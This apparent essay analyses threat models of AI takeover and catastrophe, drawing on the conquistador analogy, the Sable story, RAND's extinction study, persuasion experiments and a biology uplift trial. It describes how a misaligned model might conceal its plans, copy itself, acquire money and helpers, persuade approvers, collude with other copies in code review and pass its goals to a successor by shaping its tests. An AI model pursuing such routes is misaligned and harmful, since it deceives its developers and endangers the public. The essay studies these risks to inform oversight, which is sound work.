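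In Mexico, the timing of the epidemic supports Kokotajlo. Smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had captured the emperor and fled the capital, and it killed his allies as well as his enemies. Charles Mann's history *1493* gives disease a larger part in the fall of Tenochtitlan, but Kokotajlo notes that the attackers still had to fight their way in against a huge army. The objection that disease explains the conquest is stronger for Peru, where the epidemic helped to cause the political crisis. Kokotajlo at first limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew the limit after reading several histories, but it seems worth keeping at least for Peru.

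The military historian Bret Devereaux disagrees with both sides. He thinks disease, steel, horses, ocean-going ships or disciplined close formations would each probably have given the invaders of the Americas an overwhelming advantage on its own. He judges that Native American armies were thousands of years behind those of Old World farming societies in military technology. He also describes Portuguese warships as practically unbeatable in the Indian Ocean. If he is right, the invaders didn't need smallpox, but they did have an enormous military lead, so their success is weak evidence about what an AI system with a modest lead could do.

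In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo answered a similar point about armour. Many Spaniards gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was almost as good and more comfortable, and the expedition was nearly destroyed several times. In the original post, he had also doubted that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. That thought experiment supports the idea that strategy mattered, but nobody can test it.

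The allies matter more for the question of breadth. Kokotajlo says that 98% of Cortés's army was native, and his figures for the final assault imply about 99%. He describes conquest as persuading people to obey, with each victory bringing allies for the next battle, so a force can "start small and scale up". One participant in the talk's discussion cited Matthew Restall's history *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* and stressed that the peoples of Mexico were often already hostile to one another and looked for allies themselves. The Spanish also ruled at first through local elites and existing systems of tribute.

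The conquistadors are good evidence that a small force can recruit a large one, but they provide little evidence that it can win while remaining small. An AI system that followed their example would begin with few users and end with many helpers, who might not know they were serving it. It would need existing conflicts to exploit and a way to reach the people involved. In case A, the first people it could approach would be the developer's 2,000 staff, who have more reason than most to be suspicious of it.

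The analogy is also weak because it selects expeditions that succeeded. Kokotajlo estimates that six to a dozen others wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or other causes, and that Cortés and Pizarro nearly did too. He attributes these failures partly to a lack of other large empires to conquer, but they still show how easily a small force can fail before it finds allies.

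### A story about a barely deployed system

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, returned to the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to *More Was Possible*, a critical review in Asterisk, roughly the first two thirds of the book restate a case that took shape in blog posts and papers mostly between 2005 and 2008. The case is that training gives a superintelligent system strange goals that its developers did not choose, and that keeping humans alive is not the most efficient way to achieve those goals.

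The middle of the book tells the story of a fictional AI system called Sable. At the start, hardly anyone outside its developer uses it. While working on problems its developer has set, Sable forms a plan of its own and conceals it. It copies itself onto machines the developer does not control, acquires money, and finds people to act for it, many of whom do not know they are working for an AI system. It then causes an epidemic. The survivors need treatments and replacement workers, so they give AI systems more and more computing power and responsibility. Sable becomes intelligent enough to do without people only later.

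Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as an illustration and don't claim to know what route a real system would take. They compare the situation to a chess game against a far stronger player, where a novice can predict who will win but not the moves. The comparison is fair if the system is far stronger and has enough resources. But chess players start with the same pieces, while Sable starts with almost nothing, and sceptics doubt that it could acquire the money, machines and helpers it needs.

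Sable also becomes widely used well before the end of the story. The epidemic makes people dependent on AI, so they adopt it more widely, which gives Sable the industrial base it lacked. The story supports the claim that a system can begin a takeover with few users. It gives less support to the claim that a system could finish one without wide adoption, because Sable does so only after people have supplied it with a great deal of computing power.

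The story depends on secrecy. Every copy of the system and every helper who learns of the plan has to conceal it. A single early failure could lead the developer to shut the system down while it still had no outside resources. Surprise helped the conquistadors in the same way. By contrast, Dutch traders had warned the Japanese government before an American fleet arrived in 1853 to force Japan to open its ports, and Japan's leader stayed away from the visitors. Japan avoided conquest and soon modernised. Kokotajlo himself has raised this contrast, though he suspects that Japan's greater unity or a less greedy opponent may explain more of it. Physical limits and human institutions are further obstacles for a system like Sable, and a plan that overcomes one may still fail at another.

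### Less access requires more capability

These arguments suggest that the less access a system starts with, the more capable it has to be. A takeover requires money, machines, helpers and enough time before anyone intervenes. A system that already has most of these through ordinary use needs only enough skill to misuse them, while one that has none must get them all while people who know it well are watching. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, has described the same trade-off.

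The invented model is equally capable in both cases, but it faces different tasks:

| What a takeover needs | Case A: internal only | Case B: internal and public |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers | must win over staff or find a way to contact outsiders | already talks to large numbers of outsiders |
| Machines | has the developer's clusters, where the developer can watch it | also has access to some customers' systems |
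| Money | must obtain it from outside or misuse the developer's | may have access to some customers' accounts |
| Time | the developer can stop the model with little disruption to others | customers who rely on the model may resist a shutdown |

Wide adoption can also work against a misaligned system, because more copies have to hide the misalignment from more people. A system that is good at persuasion but bad at concealment might do better with fewer users until it needs outside help.

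How much advantage a powerful technology gives can depend on what else its holder has. The first atomic bombs gave a huge advantage to a country with bombers, bases and factories, but much less to the physicists who designed them. A participant in the discussion of Grace's guide suggested that the United States could have dominated the world in 1945 by attacking Soviet cities while it alone had the bomb. Another doubted it, because the Americans had only a few bombs and the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Grace observed that even if the plan had worked for the United States, which was already a large part of the world economy, a small group inside the project would have found it hard to do the same.

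An AI system might also attempt a takeover without being capable enough to be confident of success. Another participant noted that a government would probably refuse a gamble with a 50% chance of world domination and a 50% chance of destruction, but an AI system that cared enough about world domination might accept. The trade-off describes what a system needs to win, but a failed attempt could still kill a great many people.

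### Harms that need no lasting control

Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) concerns disasters that a small group could cause without winning anything. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make from common materials. Even if almost everyone wanted peace, a few people with a motive could destroy cities, and governments could not watch everybody.

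Bostrom's threshold for destruction is harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This is far beyond California's threshold for a catastrophic risk, but it does not require anyone to rule afterwards. A misaligned system with access to a technology this destructive would not need a decisive strategic advantage or skills greater than those of the rest of civilisation combined, because a single dangerous actor would be enough. But nobody knows whether a technology that destructive and easy to use is possible, and an AI system confined to a company's computers would still need someone or something to carry out the physical steps.

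The dispute over smallpox leads to the same distinction. The critic who thought that disease destroyed the American empires concluded that researchers should worry less about AI systems that outmanoeuvre everyone and more about AI systems that cause pandemics. Kokotajlo agreed that such a pandemic deserved study, and he suspected that an AI system generally smarter than people could create one fairly easily. But he maintained that small forces can also win by strategy. A system that followed Cortés would have to gather allies and keep enough of them to rule. If the critic is right, the number of people who use a system matters less than whether any copy can get the means to cause a disaster.

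## Check what the system can reach and what it depends on

An AI system needs machines to run on, and it can affect the world only through the equipment, accounts and people it can reach. Sceptics therefore object that a system that wrecked the economy would also wreck its own supply of electricity, chips and repairs, and that a system with no access to anything dangerous would stay harmless however clever it became. Both objections are strong against the claim that AI could cause sudden extinction, but much weaker against claims of lesser harm.

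### What keeps copies running

People and an AI system can depend on each other, and how much the system needs from people varies with the number of copies. Suppose each copy of the invented model performs 10^14 FLOP per second, so that one chip runs ten copies, and each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. Then 100 copies need 10 chips and 15 kilowatts, about as much as a dozen American homes use. The 30,000 copies in case A need 3,000 chips and 4.5 megawatts. The 3 million in case B need 300,000 chips and 450 megawatts, the output of a mid-sized power station. The 100 copies may need more than 10 chips if the model's weights do not fit on that many. Even so, a few copies could run in a rented room, while the full public service needs a working electricity grid.

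Chips eventually fail, and only a handful of specialised factories make the most advanced ones, but a system could run for years without replacements. If a tenth of its chips failed each year, about a third would still work after ten years. Electricity is a more urgent need. Power stations need fuel, operators and repair crews, and the backup generators at data centres usually have fuel for only a few days. People do nearly all of this work today, so a system that killed or scattered them would probably lose electricity long before it ran short of chips.

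People can also deliberately cut off what a system depends on. Broad and Metz note in *AI could possibly end humanity* (2026) that companies such as OpenAI can shut off a system that goes rogue, though some experts worry that future systems will resist. A shutdown works only if someone has noticed the problem and knows where the copies are, so it protects people better from a system still on its developer's clusters than from one that has copied itself elsewhere.

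### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

The American research organisation RAND examined the most extreme harm, human extinction, in its 2025 study "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence". Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed, and then tried to disprove this. They considered only whether an AI system could kill every human being, not whether it would try.

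Of the three routes they examined, they judged nuclear war the least likely to cause extinction. Nine countries together hold more than 12,000 warheads. Vermeer thinks some people would probably survive even if an AI system launched them all, because there are too few warheads to hit everyone or to irradiate all the world's farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

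The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports that RAND's researchers concluded AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the command systems have strict safeguards. They added that this could change if governments put AI models into the chain of decisions, or if a system gained unauthorised access. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), they also considered whether a system might deceive officials by persuading them that a strike was necessary or feeding them manipulated technical data. Such persuasion requires a way to reach the officials but no connection to the weapons, so isolating the weapons' computers would not prevent it.

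Disease was a more plausible route. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors out of 8.2 billion, it would have to kill all but about one person in 1.6 million. Vermeer nevertheless calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The Sociable quotes more cautious wording from the report, which says the researchers could neither determine whether extinction by this route was likely nor rule it out. An AI system would need people or generally capable robots to do the physical work. It would then have to reach communities that had isolated themselves, while the people who kept its machines running were dying.

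The last route was deliberate heating of the planet. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, but industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic the world produces each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The researchers called this a true extinction threat that could falsify their hypothesis, though they were unsure what part AI would play. An AI system would have to direct enormous chemical production without international monitors noticing.

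From the three routes, the team derived four things an AI system would need:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key cyber-physical systems, in which computers operate physical equipment such as a chemical plant
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection

They concluded that a system missing any one of these would fail. Vermeer also thinks someone could plausibly create a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

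The Existential Risk Observatory objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that the RAND researchers gave no reason why a future system should limit itself to three routes, since a superintelligent system might find one they had not imagined. This is a fair criticism of their verdicts on each route, but a weaker one of the requirement that the system survive without human maintainers. Any plan that quickly kills most people would also kill most of those who run power stations, whatever the weapon. The system would have to finish its work before the power failed, or have machines ready to replace the workers.

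RAND's results are easy to misuse as reassurance about smaller disasters. A nuclear war that left a million survivors would count as a failed extinction attempt in this study, although it would kill more than 100 million times the number of people in California's threshold.

### Capability and power

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the fullest statement of the objection from access. They distinguish a system's capability (what it can do) from its power (how far it can change its surroundings). A model may become much better at planning without gaining power, because power also requires access that other people control. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, and should. People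 therefore have many chances to intervene between an advance in capability and its effects on society.

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is that institutions adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting their future, such as whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still rely on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. They attribute the delay largely to safety, because it is hard to foresee how a complex model will behave outside its tests.

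One of their examples is a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It appeared accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Its predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which meant that someone already suspected an infection. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because each mistake could kill someone, so developers had to expand their road tests gradually. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, could teach itself to play chess in hours because losing a game does no harm.

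Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against reading too much into the number of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since then, but the difference between how many people use a system and how much they use it still matters for case B, where most users might give the model no access to anything important.

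This evidence makes it less likely that hospitals and electricity companies will soon hand over their most dangerous controls. It is weaker as a general argument that AI is safe, partly because we can learn little about exceptions from averages. One careless grid operator can black out a region even if 99 others are cautious. In the 2010 Flash Crash, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within minutes, and automated trading is one suspected cause. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the trading curbs that followed as an example of successful regulation, but the crash is also an example of automated systems gaining access to something critical before adequate safeguards existed.

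Slow adoption also offers little protection in case A. An AI company can connect its own model to its own code and clusters without waiting for a hospital board or a regulator to approve it, and the tens of thousands of agents already working inside Anthropic suggest that developers do this quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor think risks arise mainly from deployment and much less from development, but case A fits that claim only if internal use counts as deployment.

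Their safety argument also rests on resilience, which means spreading defences across society so that no single failure is disastrous. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later piece from the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains that the essay used the speed of adoption to argue that labour-market effects would be slow, and relied on resilience to address misuse. A reader can accept their account of the economy and still doubt that those defences are strong enough.

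### Context, affordances and permissions

The *Playbook* offers a way to examine a particular system's access. Stix and colleagues found no agreement on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, or on how advanced they would have to be, so they concentrate on three things outside the model that people can inspect and change today: its deployment context, its affordances, and its permissions in the narrow sense of authorisations.

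A system's deployment context is the job it does and the environment in which it does it. Contexts considered high-stakes include critical infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development.

A copy of an AI system might help run a city's water supply. Its deployment context is managing pumps at a public utility, and its network connection to the pumps is an affordance. A rule limits its permissions by letting it recommend pressure changes but requiring an engineer to make them. If the connection would accept the copy's commands anyway, the rule protects the city only as long as the copy obeys it. Removing the connection would protect the city even if the copy disobeyed the rule.

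The *Playbook* gives practical questions for each part. The utility should ask whether to use an AI system for this job at all, and whether a failure could spread to other services, such as hospitals that need the water. It should then list everything the connection makes possible, including harmful uses, and authorise only what the task requires, following the principle of least privilege. Stix and colleagues warn that a highly advanced system might manipulate poorly informed users into authorising more. An inspection of a system's access can therefore go out of date even if the model hasn't changed.

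Access matters even if the system has no hidden plan. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gives his personal views in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). He thinks that current models mostly show "bounded misalignment", meaning that they misread an instruction or pursue it by unacceptable means, but do not secretly work towards an unrelated goal. He warns that this milder fault could still be extremely harmful as people deploy AI systems in settings with higher stakes. A copy that goes too far to finish a task might only annoy an office worker, but could kill people at the water utility.

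What a system can access can matter more than how many copies are running. Suppose that in case B, a million copies answer homework questions and draft letters, and can only return text. Another 100 copies work for an electricity company and can open and close switches on its grid. If a shared fault makes all the text-only copies fail on the same afternoon, many people receive bad answers, but most can ignore them. If the 100 copies at the electricity company fail together, a whole region may lose power.

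Those 100 copies are one in 30,000 of the 3 million in case B, so an average across the whole deployment would barely reflect them. An auditor who inspected 1,000 copies at random would have about a 3% chance of finding at least one. The auditor would do better to start with a list of the most dangerous equipment and work back to the copies that can operate it.

In case A, the equivalent might be 100 copies, out of the 30,000 running internally, that can administer the developer's clusters. They could divert computing power or interfere with monitoring, but they would need access to systems outside the company before they could black out a city. A failure in case B could therefore cause more immediate damage. The internal copies might be better placed to begin a longer plan, and they exist in both cases.

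The comparison is less one-sided if the system can persuade people. A million text-only copies talk to a huge number of users, some of whom control money, equipment or other people.

### Access that nobody granted

A system that starts with few permissions may be able to acquire more. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI system could steal from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people to carry out tasks. The Observatory criticises RAND's researchers for assuming that a pathogen attack would require capable robots. That seems unfair, since according to The Sociable's summary of the report, either robots or human assistance would do. But the Observatory's point does count against the view that a system without a body must be powerless. Cortés supplied few of his own soldiers, and a system with money could likewise rely on other people.

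Anyone can rent servers or pay for a delivery, and the supplier may never learn who the customer is. Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks are harder to arrange because, as Barak points out, attackers also have to obtain materials, manufacture the weapon and distribute it without being caught. He notes that such attacks are rare, while individuals, criminal gangs and governments carry out cyberattacks all the time. He considers biological weapons the most likely exception, because many people may be able to get the materials and equipment and may mainly lack information. This suggests that a misaligned system would need the least outside help to cause purely digital harm.

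Digital access may also become harder to gain. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run because it will make fixing and updating software cheaper, though he allows that attackers may adopt the new tools sooner. Physical access will probably become easier. RAND has warned that progress in robotics, combined with advanced AI, could worsen national security risks if AI-controlled robots proliferate. Robots that can repair equipment such as generators also make AI systems a little less dependent on people.

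The Observatory's main reply is that a system could take control without killing most people. It cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people (roughly 0.01% of the population) and led a country of 9 million to surrender. The example supports the claim that coercion can require few deaths, but Germany had an air force and an army that had already invaded. A misaligned system would need some way to make equally credible threats, so the number of deaths is a poor measure of the infrastructure required.

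If a system did gain control, it would no longer have to survive without human maintainers, because it could make people keep working for it. The Observatory argues that it could then cause extinction by any means and at any speed. In that case, RAND's requirement would apply only at the end, after the system had perhaps had decades to build machines to replace its workers. The requirement doesn't apply to most harms short of takeover. For example, a system could cause a billion-dollar blackout even if it could not keep itself running afterward.

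Self-replication, in which a system copies itself onto machines it has obtained, would weaken the objection that people could shut the system down. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that models' success rate on the component tasks of self-replication rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. It cautioned that these results do not mean a model could replicate itself under real conditions. A real attempt has to combine these tasks while defenders may notice it. If an attempt took five independent steps and each succeeded 60% of the time, it would succeed about 8% of the time. A system that could retry would do better, unless a failed attempt alerted someone.

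The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists the abilities that would have to improve a great deal first: planning over long periods, hiding actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. AI agents broke into outside organisations in 2026, which is a reason to check again, for each new model, how well it can gain access to real-world systems.

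### Requirements at each level of harm

Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports that a commission convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* sees particular danger in AI agents that gain access by themselves to financial networks, key infrastructure or physical tools. Few systems would need all three kinds of access to cause a billion-dollar loss. The table separates sudden extinction from extinction after a takeover because the system's labour needs differ greatly between the two.

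| Level of harm | Access the system needs | Infrastructure it needs |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | one important system with weak safeguards, or people who will act for it | a few running copies until the damage is done |
| A disaster that costs trillions but that people can eventually contain | several critical systems, one whose failure spreads to others, or the means to start a process that continues by itself | enough machines and power to outlast the first attempts to stop it, unless the harm spreads without it |
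| Takeover | money, computing power, communications and a credible means of force | a lasting supply of power, chips and repairs, which people under its control could provide |
| Sudden extinction | the means to reach every surviving community | power and repairs without human maintainers until the last follow-up action |
| Extinction after takeover | whatever the system already controls | human labour at first, then machines that can replace it |

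## Find where people or tests must confirm its plans

A system that can reach money, machines and helpers may still fail, because people may check its requests before acting on them, and a design that looks right may not work when someone builds it. Persuasion might help the system get past a cautious official, but it can't make a faulty machine work.

### People who check before they act

Banks must verify a customer's identity before opening an account, and they watch for suspicious payments afterwards. Cloud computing providers require at least a working payment method, and some ask large customers to prove who they are. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA or hazardous chemicals screen their customers and orders. Organisations require two authorised people to approve some dangerous or expensive actions. Software teams use code review, in which a second programmer reads a change before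 it becomes part of the product.

Each check covers only part of a plan. A bank may know who its customer is without knowing that an AI system is telling the customer what to do. A seller can ask what a product is for, but often has to rely on the customer's answer. Code reviewers are better placed because they see the change itself, so they can reject harmful code without knowing who wrote it or why.

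A second check adds much protection only if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose each of two approvers wrongly accepts one harmful request in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one harmful request in a hundred gets past both. If both rely on the same misleading summary, close to one in ten could still get through. The same problem arises when a developer has copies of a model review one another's code. The copies may overlook the same faults, and misaligned copies might deliberately approve one another's harmful changes.

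This matters most in case A, where the developer must do nearly all the checking itself. Pistillo and colleagues say that human reviewers at the leading companies see only a very small share of what internal agents do. They warn that agents produce work so quickly that reviewers must either approve what they have barely examined or hand the review to more agents. People still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, but AI agents now help prepare and analyse the evaluations that inform those decisions.

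The model in case A would need approval from banks and sellers only if its plan involved dealings outside the company. It might need no outside approval to divert some of the developer's computing power, but it would need several approvals to rent a warehouse and fill it with equipment.

### Checks that depend on judgment

Many checks end with a person deciding whether an explanation is good enough. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, without being told which, and then rated it again.

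The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap, but the gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Normally it replied within a second, in 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54.

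Speed seems to have helped because it let the AI make more factual claims. Persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and whether the claims were true made little difference. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false.

The last experiment measured behaviour. AI and professional canvassers each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

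These results are worrying for any approver who relies on how convincing an explanation sounds. But the participants had no duty to refuse and little to lose. A bank clerk works from a list of required documents, and a good argument doesn't replace a missing passport. The AI's effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. Fading would hinder a plan that needs lasting support, but not one that needs only a single quick approval.

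Hackenburg and colleagues add that authentication and verification systems may prevent a persuasive AI system from reaching its targets. Their experiment with the slowed AI also suggests that, as a precaution, an organisation could limit how much a system may write to an approver and have someone else check its claims. Nobody has shown that this works for real approvals, and even the slowed AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters.

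### Whether thinking can replace testing

Yudkowsky has often illustrated the danger of superintelligence with a plan that needs almost no tests. The system calculates how to build microscopic machines that copy themselves, gets an unsuspecting person to assemble the first ones, and later uses their descendants to kill everyone at the same moment. He presents this as a lower bound on what such a system could do. If the plan is feasible, there might be no failed attempts for people to notice before the catastrophe.

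Critics with a background in computational physics reply that someone can know the laws of nature without being able to calculate what follows from them. Physicists have known the basic equation for electrons in a material for a century. To solve it exactly by brute force, a computer would have to store a value for every possible arrangement of the electrons. If it divides space into K points along each of three dimensions, then N electrons require

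values to store = K^(3N)

A pair of atoms in table salt has 28 electrons. Representing them with ten points in each direction takes 10^84 values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Researchers therefore use approximations. The time needed for one common method grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and the time for a more accurate method grows with the fourth power. Suppose they take 1 minute and 100 minutes for 100 electrons:

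| Electrons | Quick method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

The quick method often misjudges the band gap, which determines the colour of an LED, by a factor of two. The slower method is much more accurate, but it is still off by about a tenth for some simple crystals. With a thousand times as much computing power, it could handle only about 5.6 times as many electrons in the same time.

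A system also can't calculate what it has no information about. A perfect theory of steel would not reveal a crack in one particular beam.

In the early 2000s, researchers set out to build molecular-scale factories. They published about a dozen theoretical papers, many of them on tools for placing carbon atoms on a diamond surface, but they could not check whether their calculations were correct. The project's only experimental team gave up on diamond after ten months because the surface was so difficult to image that the team could not tell whether an atom had ended up in the right place.

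People who expect simulation and existing data to shorten the work point to proteins. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins from their chemical sequences with great accuracy, which sceptics had doubted even a superintelligent system could do. It used regularities learned from structures that scientists had already measured, rather than solving the equations for the electrons. A system that has read most of the scientific literature might find similar shortcuts in other fields. But AlphaFold had decades of measurements to learn from, and no comparable record exists for machines that nobody has built.

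Another reply is that a system wouldn't need to invent anything so exotic. Living cells already copy themselves, so a plan that started from biology could skip some of the hardest engineering. This fairly answers anyone who thinks the failure of one design makes every catastrophe impossible. But if proponents switch to a new mechanism whenever an expert finds a flaw in the old one, they should become at least a little less confident that some mechanism will work.

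Much of the disagreement comes down to how many tests would remain:

total time = thinking time ÷ speed-up + number of tests × time per test

Suppose a project takes 60 days of thinking and 20 two-day tests run one after another, or 100 days in total. A system that thinks 100 times as fast would finish in 40.6 days, and thinking even faster could save at most another 14 hours. But if it had good enough data to replace 15 of the tests with simulations, the project would take 10.6 days. At that point, good data can save more time than further gains in speed. The five remaining tests would still need materials and usually a helper, and each would give someone a chance to notice something wrong.

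Software is much easier to test. The model in case A could build a replica of another company's program on its developer's clusters and try thousands of attacks on it in an afternoon. The real program might differ from the replica, but the model could learn a lot before doing anything outsiders could notice. The need for tests is therefore a weak objection to most cyberattack plans, though it is a strong one to plans that rely on new physical technology.

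### A group with money and trained staff

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had spent years trying to make biological weapons. Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011) investigated its weapons programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo* through interviews and correspondence with former leaders. The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology. Yet as far as anyone knows, its biological attacks harmed no one.

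In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek attributes much of the cult's failure to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing a task and can't easily get from reading. The cult also carried out attacks after its own tests had shown that its material had no effect.

Outside checks hindered the cult even though nobody had discovered its plans. It avoided legitimate suppliers, presumably because it feared someone could trace an order, and may have got worse materials as a result. In 1990, police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police did not know about. It did not revive the biological programme until 1992.

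But a visible failure helps only if someone investigates it. Neighbours complained about a foul smell after one of the attempted attacks. Police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Meanwhile, the cult kept trying, turned to chemical weapons, and killed people with them.

One eccentric group is weak evidence about what others could do, and Bleek thinks the group's bungling mattered about as much as the difficulty of the task. A capable AI system would probably plan better and take failed tests more seriously. But it would still need someone to do the physical work, and it might struggle to tell from a helper's reports what had gone wrong.

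### A trial with beginners

If AI could teach practical skills well enough, a system could rely on untrained helpers. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI models helped 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that modelled the steps of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

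The main measure was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI help (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

AI may still have helped a little. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more of its members completed the step. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. Because so few people in either group did, the trial could have missed a real benefit.

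Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This fits with the importance of tacit knowledge, since a manual technique may be easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions. The models also made mistakes that were hard for beginners to catch, such as recommending the wrong materials.

The trial is weak evidence about current systems, because developers have released far more capable models since mid-2025. It also left out some obstacles that a real project would face. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, so participants did not have to pass sellers' checks, and the models ran without safety classifiers that might have blocked some answers.

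More importantly, the trial tested human beginners, not an AI system pursuing its own plan. A misaligned system with money might hire experienced technicians, who would need far less instruction. But experienced technicians are also more likely to work out what they are making, and the system would have to prevent that.

### What more users change

If the hypothetical model were released to the public, as in case B, customers would try its suggestions in offices, workshops and laboratories, and many would report what happened. The model would benefit from a great deal of trial and error without having to arrange it. In case A, it would have to find someone to run each physical experiment and give that person a reason to do it.

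When a customer tests a copy's suggestion, that copy may learn the result, but the others will learn it only if the developer trains on the conversation or the copies can share records. Customers also choose tests that interest them, and a million reports about baking and spreadsheets would do little to help a plan to disable an electricity grid. A misaligned copy could invent a pretext for the experiment it wanted, though some customers would ask why they should run it.

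Familiarity can also weaken checks. An engineer who has accepted 500 good recommendations from a model may barely read the next one. In case B, the institutions that should be checking a plan may also use the model. If a company uses one copy to prepare its payments and its bank uses another to look for suspicious ones, the bank's check is less independent than it appears.

But wide use also exposes rare faults. A fault that appears in one conversation in a million might go unseen for a long time among 2,000 staff, but millions of customers would soon encounter it. Someone still has to recognise it as more than an ordinary mistake and report it to a person who will act.

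Which effect is larger depends on the plan. A long physical project would gain the most from customers' trial and error, but it would also leave the most evidence for them to find. A cyberattack that the model has already rehearsed on its developer's machines would gain little from customers' experiments. Customers would also see no warning if the model behaved well in public and pursued its own goal only in the internal copies, which have the widest permissions.

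## Trace its influence on later systems

A misaligned model used only inside the company that developed it may do its greatest harm through the next model it helps to build. The developer could keep the first model private and then release a successor with some of the same faults to millions of people. The harm would still require wide adoption of the successor, even though the first model had no outside users.

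The argument has four steps:

1. A developer uses a misaligned model to write research code, prepare training data and run tests.
2. Through this work, the model's unintended goals pass to its successor.
3. The developer's tests fail to reveal them, perhaps because the first model helped to write the tests.
4. The successor is more capable, and the developer releases it widely.

Suppose the 2,000 staff in case A use their 30,000 copies to build a second model. The company sells access to it, and soon 3 million copies are running, some of them connected to customers' accounts and machines. The first model does not need to find money, recruit helpers or copy itself to other computers, because its developer distributes the successor. This route therefore requires much less capability than an escape like Sable's, if the first model's influence survives the successor's training.

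The internal copies in case B do the same research, so the same route to later systems exists there. Public use adds a second route, because customers post the model's writing online and other developers may train on it. However, customers might also notice the fault before the successor is finished.

### What developers hand over

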